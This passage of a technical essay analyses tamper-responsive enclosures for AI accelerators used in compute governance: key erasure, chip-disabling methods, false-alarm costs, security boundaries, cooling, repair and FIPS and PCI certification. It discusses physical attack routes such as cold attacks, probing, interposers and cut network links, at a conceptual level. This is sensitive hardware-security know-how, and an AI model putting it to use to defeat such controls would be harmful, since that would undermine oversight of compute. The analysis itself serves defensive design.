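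A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, whereas an H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. Overwriting all of that memory at about 3 terabytes per second would take at least 27 milliseconds and, at 700 watts, use about 19 joules. It would also require a working GPU, and an intruder may cut the GPU's power first. A small circuit with its own battery can erase the key whatever state the GPU is in.

Erasing the key to encrypted data makes the data unreadable, however much there is. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a system that does this routinely. Its ledger holds private keys with expiry dates, and once it erases a key, nobody can read the data users uploaded under that key. HSMs use the same method against intruders. IBM (2023) says its 4770 card keeps its long-term keys in ordinary flash memory, encrypted under a single key held in a special fast-erase memory. The older 4769 has the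 same kind of memory. IBM (2021) gives its erasure time as under a millisecond in one place and "within milliseconds" in another.

Erasing keys does not protect data stored in plaintext, such as the model weights in an H100's HBM. The weights would stay there until the memory lost its charge or the GPU overwrote them. The tray would also have to cut power to the HBM, and the designer would have to measure how long the contents stay readable afterward.

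Memory fades more slowly after losing power when it is cold, so IBM's cards overwrite the secrets as well as relying on the loss of power. Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Chypothermia* that cold can also stop a chip from erasing its secrets while leaving the data intact. A temperature alarm helps, but its limit has to allow for normal conditions, and they give the example of equipment that must work in the Arctic at −40 °C. An accelerator in a data centre never needs to run in such cold, so its alarm can have a much stricter limit while it is operating.

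### Noticing a silent device

The verifier also needs to know about the break-in. An alarm message is unreliable because the intruder can cut the network cable before the device sends it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should instead send frequent "all OK" signals, and that someone should investigate any accelerator that misses one, as it would if its cable were cut. IBM already ships its 4769 card with a device key that signs test messages to confirm that the card is genuine and hasn't been tampered with. Tampering erases this key, so the card can no longer sign these messages.

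For an accelerator, the verifier's server could send the tray a fresh random number once a minute, so that old answers can't be reused. The tray would sign the number with a key held in its fast-erase memory, and the server would check the signature. After ten missed answers, the server would stop accepting the tray's reports and revoke its certificate. The tray would get a new key only after an inspection.

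Many trays will go silent for innocent reasons. If each of 25,000 trays went silent unexpectedly once a year, the verifier would have about 68 cases a day and would need to check them against the repair log and camera footage before sending anyone. Revocation also depends on the sensors, because an intruder who extracts the key without setting off an alarm can keep signing "all OK" messages from a laptop.

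A revoked accelerator can no longer certify its work, and others can stop sharing secrets with it. In the protocol that Petrie and Aarne outline for forming clusters, each device encrypts its session key only for approved recipients, so a revoked accelerator could not read traffic from the others. But revocation alone would not stop an owner from taking 10,000 accelerators offline, connecting them to each other and training a model on data he already has. The verifier would know within minutes that the devices had stopped responding, which may give a treaty partner time to react.

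Expiring licences can limit how much computing an owner does offline. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that allow a chip to do a fixed amount of work, after which it shuts down or slows down until it receives a new one. Each licence names one device and has a higher serial number than the last, so the owner can't move it to another chip or reuse it. If a licence covered 30 days, 10,000 GPUs averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could still perform about 10²⁵ operations offline, a tenth of the reporting threshold for AI systems once set by US Executive Order 14110. One-day licences would cut the total by a factor of 30, but an honest operator would have to stop work after losing contact with the licensing authority for a day.

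With licensing, a mistake is easy to reverse. But an owner who defeats the licence check can use the accelerator indefinitely, unless the enclosure disables it first.

### Ways to disable an accelerator

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable a chip. Capacitors, which store electric charge, could apply an excessive voltage to critical parts of the chip. Antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could change the chip's configuration so that it no longer works. A reactive material on the chip could release enough heat to destroy its circuits. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, proposed a heatsink modified to hold a small explosive charge.

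| Method | Integration | Reversibility | Safety | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvoltage | Extra circuits; no change to the main die | Permanent if it damages the die; the owner could replace damaged parts elsewhere | Stored charge could shock a technician or start a fire | Proposal using ordinary components |
| Antifuses | Deep changes to the chip's design; no retrofit | Very hard to undo if there are thousands across the die | No blast or fumes | Antifuse memory exists; this use of it is a proposal |
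| Reactive material | A layer on the chip's surface, in the path of the heat | Permanent if it destroys the circuits | Intense heat, and possibly fumes | Experimental |
| Modified heatsink | A replacement heatsink; no change to the die | Permanent if it breaks the die | Explosive; needs permits, trained staff and containment | A few tests on an older GPU |

Antifuses are probably the best choice for a future accelerator because they are safe to handle and hard to repair. If closing one took 10 microseconds, closing a million one after another would take 10 seconds, so the chip would need to close many at once or start with the most important ones to meet the timing condition. The designer would also have to make sure that closing more antifuses could never restore a function, the kind of mistake Kate claims to have found in the fuses of NVIDIA's GA100.

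Overvoltage is easier to add to existing accelerators. Petrie and Aarne consider it a good option for retrofitting but give no test results. A designer would have to show that the surge reliably damages the die and not just the surrounding power circuitry, which a repair shop could replace.

The speaker reported eight tests of various arrangements on an NVIDIA P100, an accelerator introduced in 2016. Four destroyed or shattered the chip, one dislodged it, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The modified heatsink was tested only once, and it pulverised the chip. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, and showing a rate of at least 99% would take about 300 successes without a failure. The speaker called the approach suitable for immediate deployment, but left developing and certifying a safe container to future work. Data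 centres seem unlikely to allow the device near their technicians until that work is done.

O'Gara and colleagues also mention less destructive options, such as deleting either a key the chip needs to start or the calibration constants for its input and output circuits. The 4769 stops working in roughly this way, because it can't finish starting up without its erased secrets. On an accelerator, these methods would be safer than physical destruction but easier to reverse. For example, an owner who had copied the calibration constants beforehand might be able to restore them.

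Destructive methods also stop protecting the GPU when their stored energy runs out, leaving an intruder with a working chip. Key erasure doesn't have this problem, because a volatile key memory loses its key when its battery dies, which is inconvenient but safe. The operator of a destructive device therefore has to keep it charged, even in storage and during shipping. O'Gara and colleagues compare this to the constant refrigeration that some goods need in transit.

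### Matching the response to the asset

If the enclosure protects a secret, erasure is the right response. An intruder who gets in after the keys are erased can't forge reports or decrypt stored weights, and the accelerator can return to service after an inspection. Erasure and revocation are also enough to enforce a rule about past use.

If the enclosure is meant to enforce a rule about the accelerator's future use, erasing the keys may leave the owner with a working accelerator that has no controls. Only disabling the chip prevents this, unless the die is designed not to run without the enclosure's key.

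Disabling the chip does not protect secrets well on its own. A surge that ruins the GPU's arithmetic circuits might leave a separate key memory readable. A tray that holds another party's weights and is also subject to a limit on future use needs both erasure and disablement, with erasure first because it is faster. The speaker at BSides Las Vegas argued that physical destruction gives stronger guarantees than erasure, because an attacker with unlimited time may recover secrets from a chip that survives. The argument is strongest for keys stored in permanent fuses, such as NVIDIA's device identity key.

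### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a data centre has N GPUs, each with a yearly probability p that a false alarm destroys it, and each is worth v dollars. The average yearly loss is

L = N × p × v.

If 0.1% of an operator's 100,000 GPUs are disabled by false triggers each year, the operator loses 100 GPUs. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that is $3 million a year from a fleet worth $3 billion, which a large company could probably accept. A training run that used all 100,000 GPUs would lose one about every 3.7 days and would have to be able to continue without it.

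However, a rate of 0.1% a year is difficult to achieve. A sensor that takes one reading a second would have to give no more than one false alarm in about 32 billion readings, and the alarm threshold needed for this limits how small an intrusion it can detect. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting a network of sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker has no single point to disable. If each GPU had ten sensors that could each trigger the response, each with a false-trigger rate of 0.1% a year, the loss would be about $30 million a year.

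False alarms cost far less if the response only erases keys. If inspecting a tray and giving it a new key cost $1,000, then 100 false alarms a year would cost $100,000. The operator could therefore use a much more sensitive alarm for erasure than for destruction.

### When many devices trigger at once

These averages assume that false alarms are independent. In that case, the data centre would lose between 70 and 130 GPUs nearly every year. A single event that affects many enclosures could be much more expensive. If a cooling failure triggered 5,000 of them, each holding one GPU, the operator would lose $150 million. If this happened once in 20 years, it would add $7.5 million to the average yearly cost, more than twice the loss from independent false alarms.

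Other shared causes include a power surge, a cold night in an aircraft hold, batteries from the same batch running down in the same month, and routine maintenance. According to Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect*, a technician who replaces the unit's fan tray with the mains power off has an hour to fit the new one before risking a tamper event, because the backup batteries are in the tray. If a team switched off a row of these units and left the trays out for two hours, it could trigger all of them. The owner could restore an nShield's keys afterwards but could not recover a destroyed GPU.

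A saboteur could trigger the response deliberately, which is easier than theft because he doesn't have to get past the sensors. If he forced open 50 four-GPU trays during a night shift, he would destroy 200 GPUs worth $6 million. A trigger that worked over the network could do far more damage, so the response circuit should have no network connection. Extra components can also add risk. Petrie and Aarne suggest using guarantee processors from several manufacturers to check one another, but note that a single compromised processor might then be able to sabotage the accelerator. To prevent this, they suggest settling disagreements by a vote among three processors.

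The owner may also have reasons to trigger the response. IBM's 4764 card has a wire that its owner can remove to erase the secrets before sending the card away for repair. This is useful to a bank, but the owner of a regulated accelerator could use a similar feature to destroy the records of a forbidden training run and then blame a faulty sensor. The accelerator could send signed records to the verifier every hour, so that erasure would destroy at most an hour of evidence. It should also keep a permanent record of each alarm, as the nShield does.

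### Staged responses

A staged response starts with a step that is easy to reverse and destroys something only if the situation gets worse or the evidence of an intrusion is strong. The 4769 has two main stages. In a "soft tamper", the card stops working until conditions return to normal but keeps its secrets. In a "hard tamper", it erases them and never works again. The IBM security policy for the card gives these limits:

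| What the card senses | Stop and keep the secrets | Erase the secrets permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Below 0 °C or above 83 °C | Below −38 °C or above 90 °C |
| 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| Battery | No such stage | Below 2.4 V |
| Mesh | No such stage | A break or short circuit |

If the cooling fails, the card stops at 83 °C, which reduces the heat it gives off and may keep it from ever reaching 90 °C. An accelerator would benefit more from stopping because it gives off far more heat at full load. An enclosure that paused its GPUs when they became too hot could prevent most of the $150 million loss in the cooling example. The mesh has no milder stage because weather and failed fans don't cut wires.

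A further stage could lock the device until someone has investigated. Thales' *Tamper Protection* describes HSMs that stay locked after an alarm until the appropriate authority clears it or somebody resets the unit. On an accelerator, the owner must not be able to do either alone, so the device could use a system like the nShield's administrator cards, with the cards divided between the owner and the verifier. If pauses and locks kept 95 of the 100 yearly false alarms from destroying a GPU, the yearly loss would fall from $3 million to $150,000.

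An attacker can also exploit each reversible stage. A device that has paused but kept its secrets leaves them in place while the attacker works. The enclosure should therefore erase its keys if an unexplained pause lasts more than a few minutes. Operators can accept this because keys are easy to replace.

Waiting to disable the GPU is riskier. The enclosure could erase the keys as soon as the mesh breaks and disable the GPU only when a second sensor confirms the intrusion. But the wait counts towards t_act, and the intruder can use it to look for the response circuit. If he could reach the circuit in ten seconds, the confirmation and the response would both have to finish within that time. Waiting for a person to approve the response over the network would take too long, and the intruder could block the approval by cutting the cable.

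## Where to draw the boundary, and how to cool and repair what is inside

A designer can draw the security boundary around a single die, a whole data centre, or anything in between. A smaller boundary leaves more wiring outside, where an attacker can tap it, while a larger one puts more accelerators within reach of a single break-in. The size also affects how heat gets out and how often someone must open the enclosure for repairs.

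### From the die to the building

The table compares six boundaries, using the layout of the GB200 NVL72 rack.

| Boundary | Where an intruder would attack | Links that need encryption | Retrofit effort | GPUs exposed by one breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Back of the silicon, power contacts | HBM, NVLink, PCIe | Impossible; needs a new chip | 1 |
| Package | Lid, edges, contacts underneath | NVLink, PCIe | Very high | 1 |
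| Board | Both faces, connectors, cold plates | NVLink, network, management | High; differs for each board design | 2 |
| Tray | Walls, vents or pipes, sockets | NVLink, network, management | Moderate; trays have standard dimensions | 4 |
| Rack | Doors, panels, cable and pipe entries | Network, management | Moderate | 72 |
| Data centre | Staff, doors, deliveries | Lines leaving the building | Low; walls and guards already exist | All of them |

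One advantage of a chip-sized boundary, according to Petrie and Aarne, is that tampering with logic on the chip probably requires advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. Another is that the manufacturer can add the protection early, before anyone can divert the chip. However, they estimate that accelerators with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the manufacturer's work to displace unprotected ones in frontier AI development. A chip-sized boundary also leaves out the CPU and its memory, which the interposer attacks of 2025 targeted.

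Larger enclosures are probably quicker to build because they depend less on the details of one accelerator. The NVL72 follows an open rack standard called MGX, so an outside company could design an enclosure to fit the standard's dimensions. A larger enclosure also needs less wall per GPU. A rack measuring 60 × 120 × 220 centimetres has about 9.4 square metres of surface, or 0.13 per GPU. Enclosing each tray separately would take about 0.23 square metres per GPU if each tray were the size of the rack server measured earlier.

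The drawback of a larger enclosure is that one breach exposes more hardware. If an enclosure holds m accelerators and costs B to break into, an attacker pays B/m per accelerator. At $40,000 per break-in, that is $10,000 per GPU for a four-GPU tray and about $560 for an equally strong 72-GPU rack. To deter an attacker as well as the tray does, the rack would have to cost $720,000 to break into. The cost per accelerator matters most for enforcing rules about future use. It matters less for protecting model weights, because a single breach is enough to steal them.

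Server-sized enclosures already exist. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as a cloud-ready server with full hardware anti-tamper protection. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of Private Machines' product, but thought it unclear how well it would resist an attack by a state. The owner's technicians work inside a building, so it is an enclosure only in a loose sense, and its security depends more on watching people than on detecting holes in the walls.

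### Encrypting the links that cross the wall

Any boundary smaller than the rack leaves NVLink cables outside, so the GPUs have to encrypt what they send over them. Other links have standard methods for encrypting and authenticating traffic, such as PCIe IDE for PCIe and MACsec for Ethernet. ServeTheHome reports that AMD's Versal Premium platform uses both and also encrypts memory with rolling counters. A counter that changes at every write makes the same data look different each time it is encrypted, which would prevent the matching that WireTap and TEE.fail relied on.

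NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, is the current example for AI accelerators. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and NVLink connections, and is the first rack-scale platform to offer confidential computing across all three. But according to Supermicro's *Secure AI*, Blackwell systems such as the HGX B300 and GB300 NVL72 already encrypted NVLink. Rubin's advance is probably a single protected environment that can cover the whole rack. "Every bus" might include the wiring to HBM, but the phrase is too vague for a designer to rely on.

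The encryption load is growing as links get faster. According to VentureBeat, each Rubin GPU has 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, twice as much as in the GB300 system, and about 22 terabytes per second of HBM bandwidth, up from about 8. Four-bit computing capacity is 2.5 times as high. If encryption needed the same number of operations per byte on both generations, NVLink encryption would use a fifth less of the chip's capacity on Rubin, and HBM encryption about a tenth more. The increase for HBM slightly strengthens the case for keeping the memory inside the boundary.

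Encrypting the cables doesn't let a verifier see what the GPUs are doing. A company that trains models in its own data centre is both customer and operator, so it can read its own data and choose which GPUs to connect.

In Petrie and Aarne's cluster protocol, the guarantee processor would therefore control key exchange. The owner first declares which devices will communicate, and each guarantee processor can request permission from an outside authority to send to its recipients, perhaps with a limit on bandwidth or time. This process also gives the guarantee processors the size of the cluster.

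An interlock is a component that all the data must pass through. The easiest place for one is the network card, because operators can already replace it with another manufacturer's product. A modern card handles up to 100 gigabytes per second, about one thirty-sixth of a Rubin GPU's NVLink bandwidth. But data moving between trays over NVLink would bypass an interlock in the network card, so this placement fits best with a rack-sized boundary, which encloses all the NVLink cables. With tray-sized boundaries, the guarantee processors would need to control the NVLink keys or monitor that traffic some other way.

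A switch that only forwards encrypted data between GPUs can stay outside the boundary, but one that adds up numbers from several GPUs has to decrypt them first, so it needs its own enclosure. Encryption leaves the timing and volume of traffic visible unless the GPUs send dummy data to disguise them.

### Why an HSM's wrapping would overheat a GPU

For heat flowing steadily through a flat layer, the temperature difference across it is

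ΔT = P × L / (k × A),

where P is the heat in watts, L the thickness of the layer, k its thermal conductivity and A its area.

A wrapping of ordinary resin 2 millimetres thick, with an area of 300 square centimetres and a thermal conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, would make the inside 2.4 °C hotter than the outside if it had to conduct the IBM 4758's 7.2 watts. With the 1,200 watts of a B200, the difference would be 400 °C, so the chip would fail long before it reached a steady temperature.

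Cooling a tray with four B200s means removing 4,800 watts of heat from the GPUs alone. The Rubin generation probably produces more heat, given its higher computing capacity. Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to get the heat out, but give no test results.

### Four cooling designs

The smallest boundary passes between the chip and the cold plate, a metal block with coolant flowing through it. The barrier has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If a B200's heat leaves through about 16 square centimetres of silicon, a barrier 0.1 millimetres thick would add the following:

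| Barrier material | Thermal conductivity, W/(m·K) | Added temperature difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plastic film | 0.2 | 375 °C |
| Plastic filled with heat-conducting particles | 3 | 25 °C |
| Silicon | about 100 | 0.75 °C |

The joints between layers would add more. A plastic mesh like the one around an HSM therefore can't be used here, though a silicon barrier might work. This design has no coolant feed-through, and technicians can service the pipes and pumps without crossing the boundary. But the barrier protects only the top of the chip, and the circuit that reads its sensors also has to be inside the boundary.

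The second design puts the cold plates inside the enclosure and runs the coolant pipes through its wall. This adds almost no thermal resistance. Removing 4,800 watts would take about 7 litres of water per minute if the water warms by 10 °C as it passes through the tray.

An intruder could push a flexible tool down a coolant pipe from outside and cut through its side into the enclosure, so the boundary has to include the walls of the pipes and cold plates. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the pipe's opening with a layer that lets liquid through but stops a probe. If that layer blocked half the opening, the coolant would move twice as fast through the rest, and the pressure loss there would rise about fourfold. The owner also controls the coolant supply and could use it to chill or overheat the tray, so the temperature sensors have to be inside the enclosure.

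In the third design, coolant circulates in a sealed loop inside the enclosure and passes its heat to an outer loop through a heat exchanger in the wall, so no coolant crosses the boundary. The exchanger adds a temperature difference, so the chips run hotter unless the outer coolant is colder. But it also spreads the heat over a much larger area than the chip does. Plates totalling half a square metre would carry only about 1 watt per square centimetre. At that density, the plastic film that added 375 °C under the cold plate would add about 5 °C. A mesh could therefore cover the exchanger wall, which needs protection because it is thin and an intruder can reach it from the outer loop. However, the inner loop needs its own pump, and somebody has to open the enclosure when the pump fails.

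Air-cooled trays need much larger openings. Removing 4,800 watts of heat takes about 0.27 cubic metres of air per second if the air warms by 15 °C. The air would have to move at about 6.5 metres per second through the whole front of a server 45 centimetres wide and 9 centimetres high. Petrie and Aarne propose filling the openings with a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. If the foam added 200 pascals of pressure loss, fans that were 50% efficient would use about 106 more watts, roughly 2% of the GPUs' power. Dust would gradually increase the pressure loss and might also change the radio reading.

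Foam suits older air-cooled servers better than the newest racks. The NVL72 needs liquid cooling because air-cooled trays are taller, which would put its GPUs farther apart and require longer cables between them. Running pipes through the wall is probably the simplest way to cool a tray enclosure added to existing hardware. The sealed loop has fewer openings but makes repair harder.

### How long an enclosure can stay closed

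Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody opens once it has been closed. Whether that is practical depends on how many devices it holds. If n devices fail independently, each at an average rate r per year, the probability that none fails in T years is

P = e^(−nrT).

For 72 GPUs at 5% a year, nrT is 3.6 after one year and P is about 2.7%. That 5% is an illustrative rate, and the result is sensitive to it:

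| Yearly failure rate per GPU | Tray of 4 needs no repair in a year | Rack of 72 needs no repair in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 49% |
| 5% | 82% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 67% | 0.07% |

The rate should count only failures that require someone to open the enclosure. A restart might fix a frozen GPU, for example, but a leaking pipe or a failed voltage regulator would need a technician.

Spare capacity lets an enclosure stay closed after some of its devices fail, just as solid-state drives replace worn memory with spare memory. If an operator needs 64 working GPUs and seals 72 in a rack, there is about a 99% chance that at least 64 will still work after a year at the 5% annual failure rate. After five years, the operator could count on only 48 of the 72 with the same confidence. A tray needs proportionally more spares. If one in four of its GPUs is a spare, it has about the same chance of having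 enough after one year.

Spare GPUs can do useful work until others fail, but the operator still has to buy them. Guaranteeing 64 GPUs by buying 72 means buying 12.5% more. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that the tolerable cost increase is 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level support. They also note that spare capacity works better in the NVL72, where GPUs connect through central switches, than in a grid like the one that links Google's TPU accelerators, where one failed device disrupts the routes between others.

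### Opening an enclosure under supervision

Without enough spares, somebody has to open the enclosure for repairs. AMD advises customers to keep systems closed except when authorised staff maintain or repair them, and MITRE's *Physical Enclosure Hardening* recommends keeping maintenance records. For a regulated accelerator, the verifier also needs a say in who is authorised.

Before a repair, the owner and the verifier could each approve a maintenance period. The enclosure would then send a final signed report and erase its keys. If it also had a mechanism to destroy the GPUs, someone would have to disarm that mechanism first, or opening the enclosure would destroy the GPUs and cost more than the fault. An attacker who could forge the approval to disarm it would not need to defeat any sensor, so disarming should require both parties to be present.

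The technician then replaces the failed part, and an inspector compares the board with reference images before anyone closes the lid. The enclosure records a new sensor baseline and gets a new key. If the failed part is a GPU, it may still hold its fused identity key, so the verifier should revoke that key and watch the chip's destruction.

If 5% of GPUs fail each year, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would have about 5,000 failures a year. The operator could open a tray for each failure, or open every rack once a year and repair everything in it.

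| | Tray boundary | Rack boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Openings per year | about 5,000 | about 1,390 |
| GPUs exposed each time | 4 | 72 |
| Total GPU exposures per year | about 20,000 | about 100,000 |

A boundary around the whole rack requires fewer visits, but each visit gives a technician access to 72 GPUs, most of them working. Drawing the boundary around each tray instead reduces the total exposure by a factor of five.

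Trays also allow a better repair system, in which a technician could pull out the sealed tray, slide in a sealed spare and send the faulty one to a workshop where inspectors are always present. The data centre would swap about 14 trays a day. If repairs took a week, about 96 of its 25,000 trays, or 0.4%, would be away at any time. The operator would need somewhat more spares than that to cover busy weeks, but far fewer than sealed racks would require. If each repair took two hours of an inspector's time, the workshop would need about four inspectors a day. Each tray would need power, data and coolant connectors that technicians can reach from outside, and a battery to keep the sensors running on the way to the workshop.

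For these reasons, the tray is probably the best boundary for accelerators that need regular repair, as long as the NVLink traffic leaving it is encrypted. A rack boundary is more attractive if failures turn out to be rare or the links can't be protected.

### AMD's protective die and TamperSec's enclosures

In November 2026, AMD announced the Versal TR family, commercial chips with a barrier against attacks through the back of the silicon. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reprints the company's press release. AMD bonds a second die full of sensors to the whole back of the main one. The second die is meant to detect physical attacks, and the chip won't start if somebody removes or tampers with that die. AMD has also added a detector for voltage glitches that hit two power supplies at once.

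AMD says the two dies have a "cryptographic binding" but hasn't explained the term. TechRadar suggests it may stop an attacker from substituting another protective die. The press release also gives no reaction time for an attack on a running chip, and the reaction time is what matters if the keys are already in memory.

The French research institute CEA-Leti had already presented a shield for the back of secure chips in 2017. According to TechRadar, high cost and the need for custom designs have held such defences back. AMD's version would be available as an ordinary product. The company calls it the first of its kind among FPGA-based chips, citing its own comparison with competitors.

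All the performance claims so far come from AMD. It expects to provide the first samples in the second half of 2027 and to start production in the first half of 2028, so outside laboratories can't yet test the chips. AMD warns in a footnote that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified kinds of attack.

Versal TR chips are not GPUs, and the fastest can do up to 369 trillion eight-bit operations per second, less than a fifth of an H100's figure. AMD has not shown that the same construction could carry the heat of a large accelerator, though the calculation for silicon suggests that the thickness of the extra die need not prevent it. The chips may be more useful as guarantee processors. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists data centre networking among their intended uses, and the network card is a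 promising place for a guarantee processor. The tray would still need its own enclosure, because a shield on the Versal chip does not protect the GPU, the memory or the wiring between them.

The start-up TamperSec is working on enclosures specifically for AI hardware. Its recruitment notice *Cofounder* describes them as "wrapped around AI chips". TamperSec says in another notice that its product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips and stops attackers from stealing model weights or disabling on-chip governance mechanisms. The nanometre claim presumably means that the enclosure keeps tools such as focused ion beams away from the silicon, since a sensor in the enclosure wall does not detect changes that small.

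The product seems to have been at an early stage, since the same notice was for an engineer to design the sensor layers, conductive traces and shielding, and to test them under electromagnetic interference and heat. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* lists a recommended grant to TamperSec of $376,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and a smaller sum from Blake Borgeson. That is enough to build prototypes, but probably not to qualify an enclosure for thousands of data centre trays. There appear to be no public independent tests of how well a TamperSec enclosure resists intruders or how often it raises false alarms around a working GPU.

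## How enclosures are tested and who can trust them

Laboratories licensed by the US government test HSMs against a standard called FIPS 140, and the US standards institute, NIST, publishes the results. A bank that buys an HSM can ask for its certificate. There seems to be no comparable scheme for enclosures around AI accelerators. The closest models are FIPS 140 and the payment-card industry's tests for card terminals.

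### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in 2019 and takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. A 2024 primer from AMD summarises the physical requirements for each level.

| Level | Construction | Effect of an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating | None required |
| 2 | Tamper-evident materials that also hide the inner workings from view | Leaves a sign for an inspector |
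| 3 | Strong or hard enclosure, openings that resist probes, sensors on removable covers and doors | Opening a cover erases unprotected secrets at once |
| 4 | Sensors around the entire enclosure, protection against deliberately induced faults | A breach anywhere erases them |

A Level 3 device must respond to tampering, not just show evidence of it, but only at its covers and doors. Its walls must be hard but need not contain sensors, so it may not detect someone drilling through its side. Level 4 requires the device to detect and respond to that too. Level 3 also requires seals with unique numbers or other identifying marks, and protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages. The manufacturer can either build in features that keep the device secure under those conditions or have a laboratory test that it stays secure without them. At Level 4, the features are compulsory.

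The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is much larger than the others. *Tamper Resistance* explains that IBM engineers originally proposed six levels. The US government adopted the first three and made the sixth its Level 4. Experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack, and for years many of the better commercial products aimed for an unofficial "level 3.5". A skilled attacker could therefore find an accelerator enclosure advertised as Level 3 easy to defeat.

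### Level 4 devices in late 2026

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. HashiCorp describes Private Machines' SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server certified to Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard.

FIPS 140-2 certificates have now reached the end of their term. NIST set 21 September 2026 as their last active day, after which they move to a Historical List. IBM's 4767 was already on that list, according to NIST's *Certificate #3164*, and NIST's *Certificate #4558* gives the September date for the newer 4770. The cards still work as before, but Allison points out in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that US agencies "should not include" Historical devices in new purchases. A treaty that required an active Level 4 certificate would have stopped accepting the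 4770 on the basis of Certificate #4558 after that date, even though the card had not changed.

Private Machines' newer product, the ENFORCER R2, was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. NIST certified it on 9 November 2026. NIST's list of active certificates had 771 entries in late November, but it does not give their security levels, so it cannot be used to confirm that the R2 reached Level 4 or to update the 2025 count.

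NVIDIA's H100 has also been on the list since July 2026. A Level 1 certificate requires only ordinary components, so the listing alone doesn't show that the GPU resists physical attack. By then, the H100 had been on sale for more than three years, and NVIDIA had already released its successor. A certification scheme for accelerator enclosures would have to work faster, or the enclosures would have to fit several generations of hardware.

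### How the payment-card industry scores attacks

FIPS 140 testing mostly checks whether a device has the required protections. Testing under PIN Transaction Security, the payment-card industry's scheme for terminals, also rates how hard an attack would be. The laboratory identifies the easiest attack it can and assigns points for the time, skill, equipment, knowledge of the design and number of sample terminals the attack requires. The terminal passes if the total is above a set minimum.

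The payment-card scheme scores developing an attack separately from repeating it on another terminal. These scores correspond to the fixed cost F and the per-device cost c of defeating a governance scheme. If the first attack on a terminal design takes a year and each later one takes ten minutes, the design scores high on the first part and low on the second. A FIPS level doesn't provide this information, so the payment-card method is the better starting point for accelerators.

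Its scores can become outdated, though. Only well-funded laboratories used to have focused ion beam workstations, but *Tamper Resistance* says anyone can now rent one for about $100 an hour. The minimum scores also reflect what a thief could gain from card fraud, whereas a state might gain thousands of unrestricted accelerators.

### What the breaks showed about certification

The IBM 4758 was the first commercial product to reach Level 4. Cryptsoft has a copy of one of the card's certificate entries, titled with the card's name and "Miniboot Layers 0 and 1", part of its built-in software. The entry does not mention the banking application through which Cambridge researchers later extracted keys and PINs, so the application was probably outside the evaluation. Even if the certificate was correct about the hardware, a bank that relied on it could still have its keys stolen through the application.

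Most of the application's flaws came from keeping it compatible with older equipment. Visa also required new commands from time to time, and these introduced weaknesses in all the security modules banks used. A guarantee processor would face the same problem, because its owners and regulators would want to update its rules. *Tamper Resistance* also describes a 2019 attack on another manufacturer's HSM, in which two researchers found a software flaw that let them install their own firmware and read out every secret without having to defeat a tamper sensor.

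In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of Cambridge examined two widely used payment terminals that had passed certification. Sensors protected the processor and keypad, but the PIN and card details travelled over an exposed connection between the processor and the customer's card. The evaluators had approved terminals that protected only part of the path these secrets took. An enclosure that covered a GPU but not its CPU would have the same fault, which the TEE.fail attack exploited in servers.

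Incentives may have contributed. Manufacturers usually choose and pay the laboratory, so a laboratory that fails too many products risks losing customers. For accelerators, the verifier should choose the laboratory, and the laboratory should earn more if it finds a working attack.

### Why an HSM's certificate does not cover a GPU tray

A certificate applies to a particular product. NIST's entry for the ENFORCER R1, the R2's predecessor, lists four hardware versions, the exact firmware and a reference to components excluded from the evaluation. According to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*, tampering with the enclosure immediately erases its secrets. The hardware version names seem to refer to compact Supermicro motherboards, so this is probably the certified product most similar to an accelerator tray, but the processors on such boards give off far less heat than four B200s. Adding coolant pipes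 and high-speed connectors would create openings that no laboratory has tested.

FIPS 140-3 also covers only part of what a tray's enclosure has to do. It requires the device to erase secrets, so a laboratory could pass an enclosure without checking whether its response would disable a GPU. The standard doesn't certify how often an enclosure gives false alarms either, though the operator of a data centre with 25,000 trays needs to know this in advance.

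### A test programme for a GPU tray

Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but find it hard to estimate how much defeating each additional device would cost. A test programme should mainly aim to measure that cost. Petrie and Aarne recommend attacks by an outside team and trials in realistic conditions, and estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years. Measuring the cost of an attack as well would require a larger programme. The budgets and results below are illustrative.

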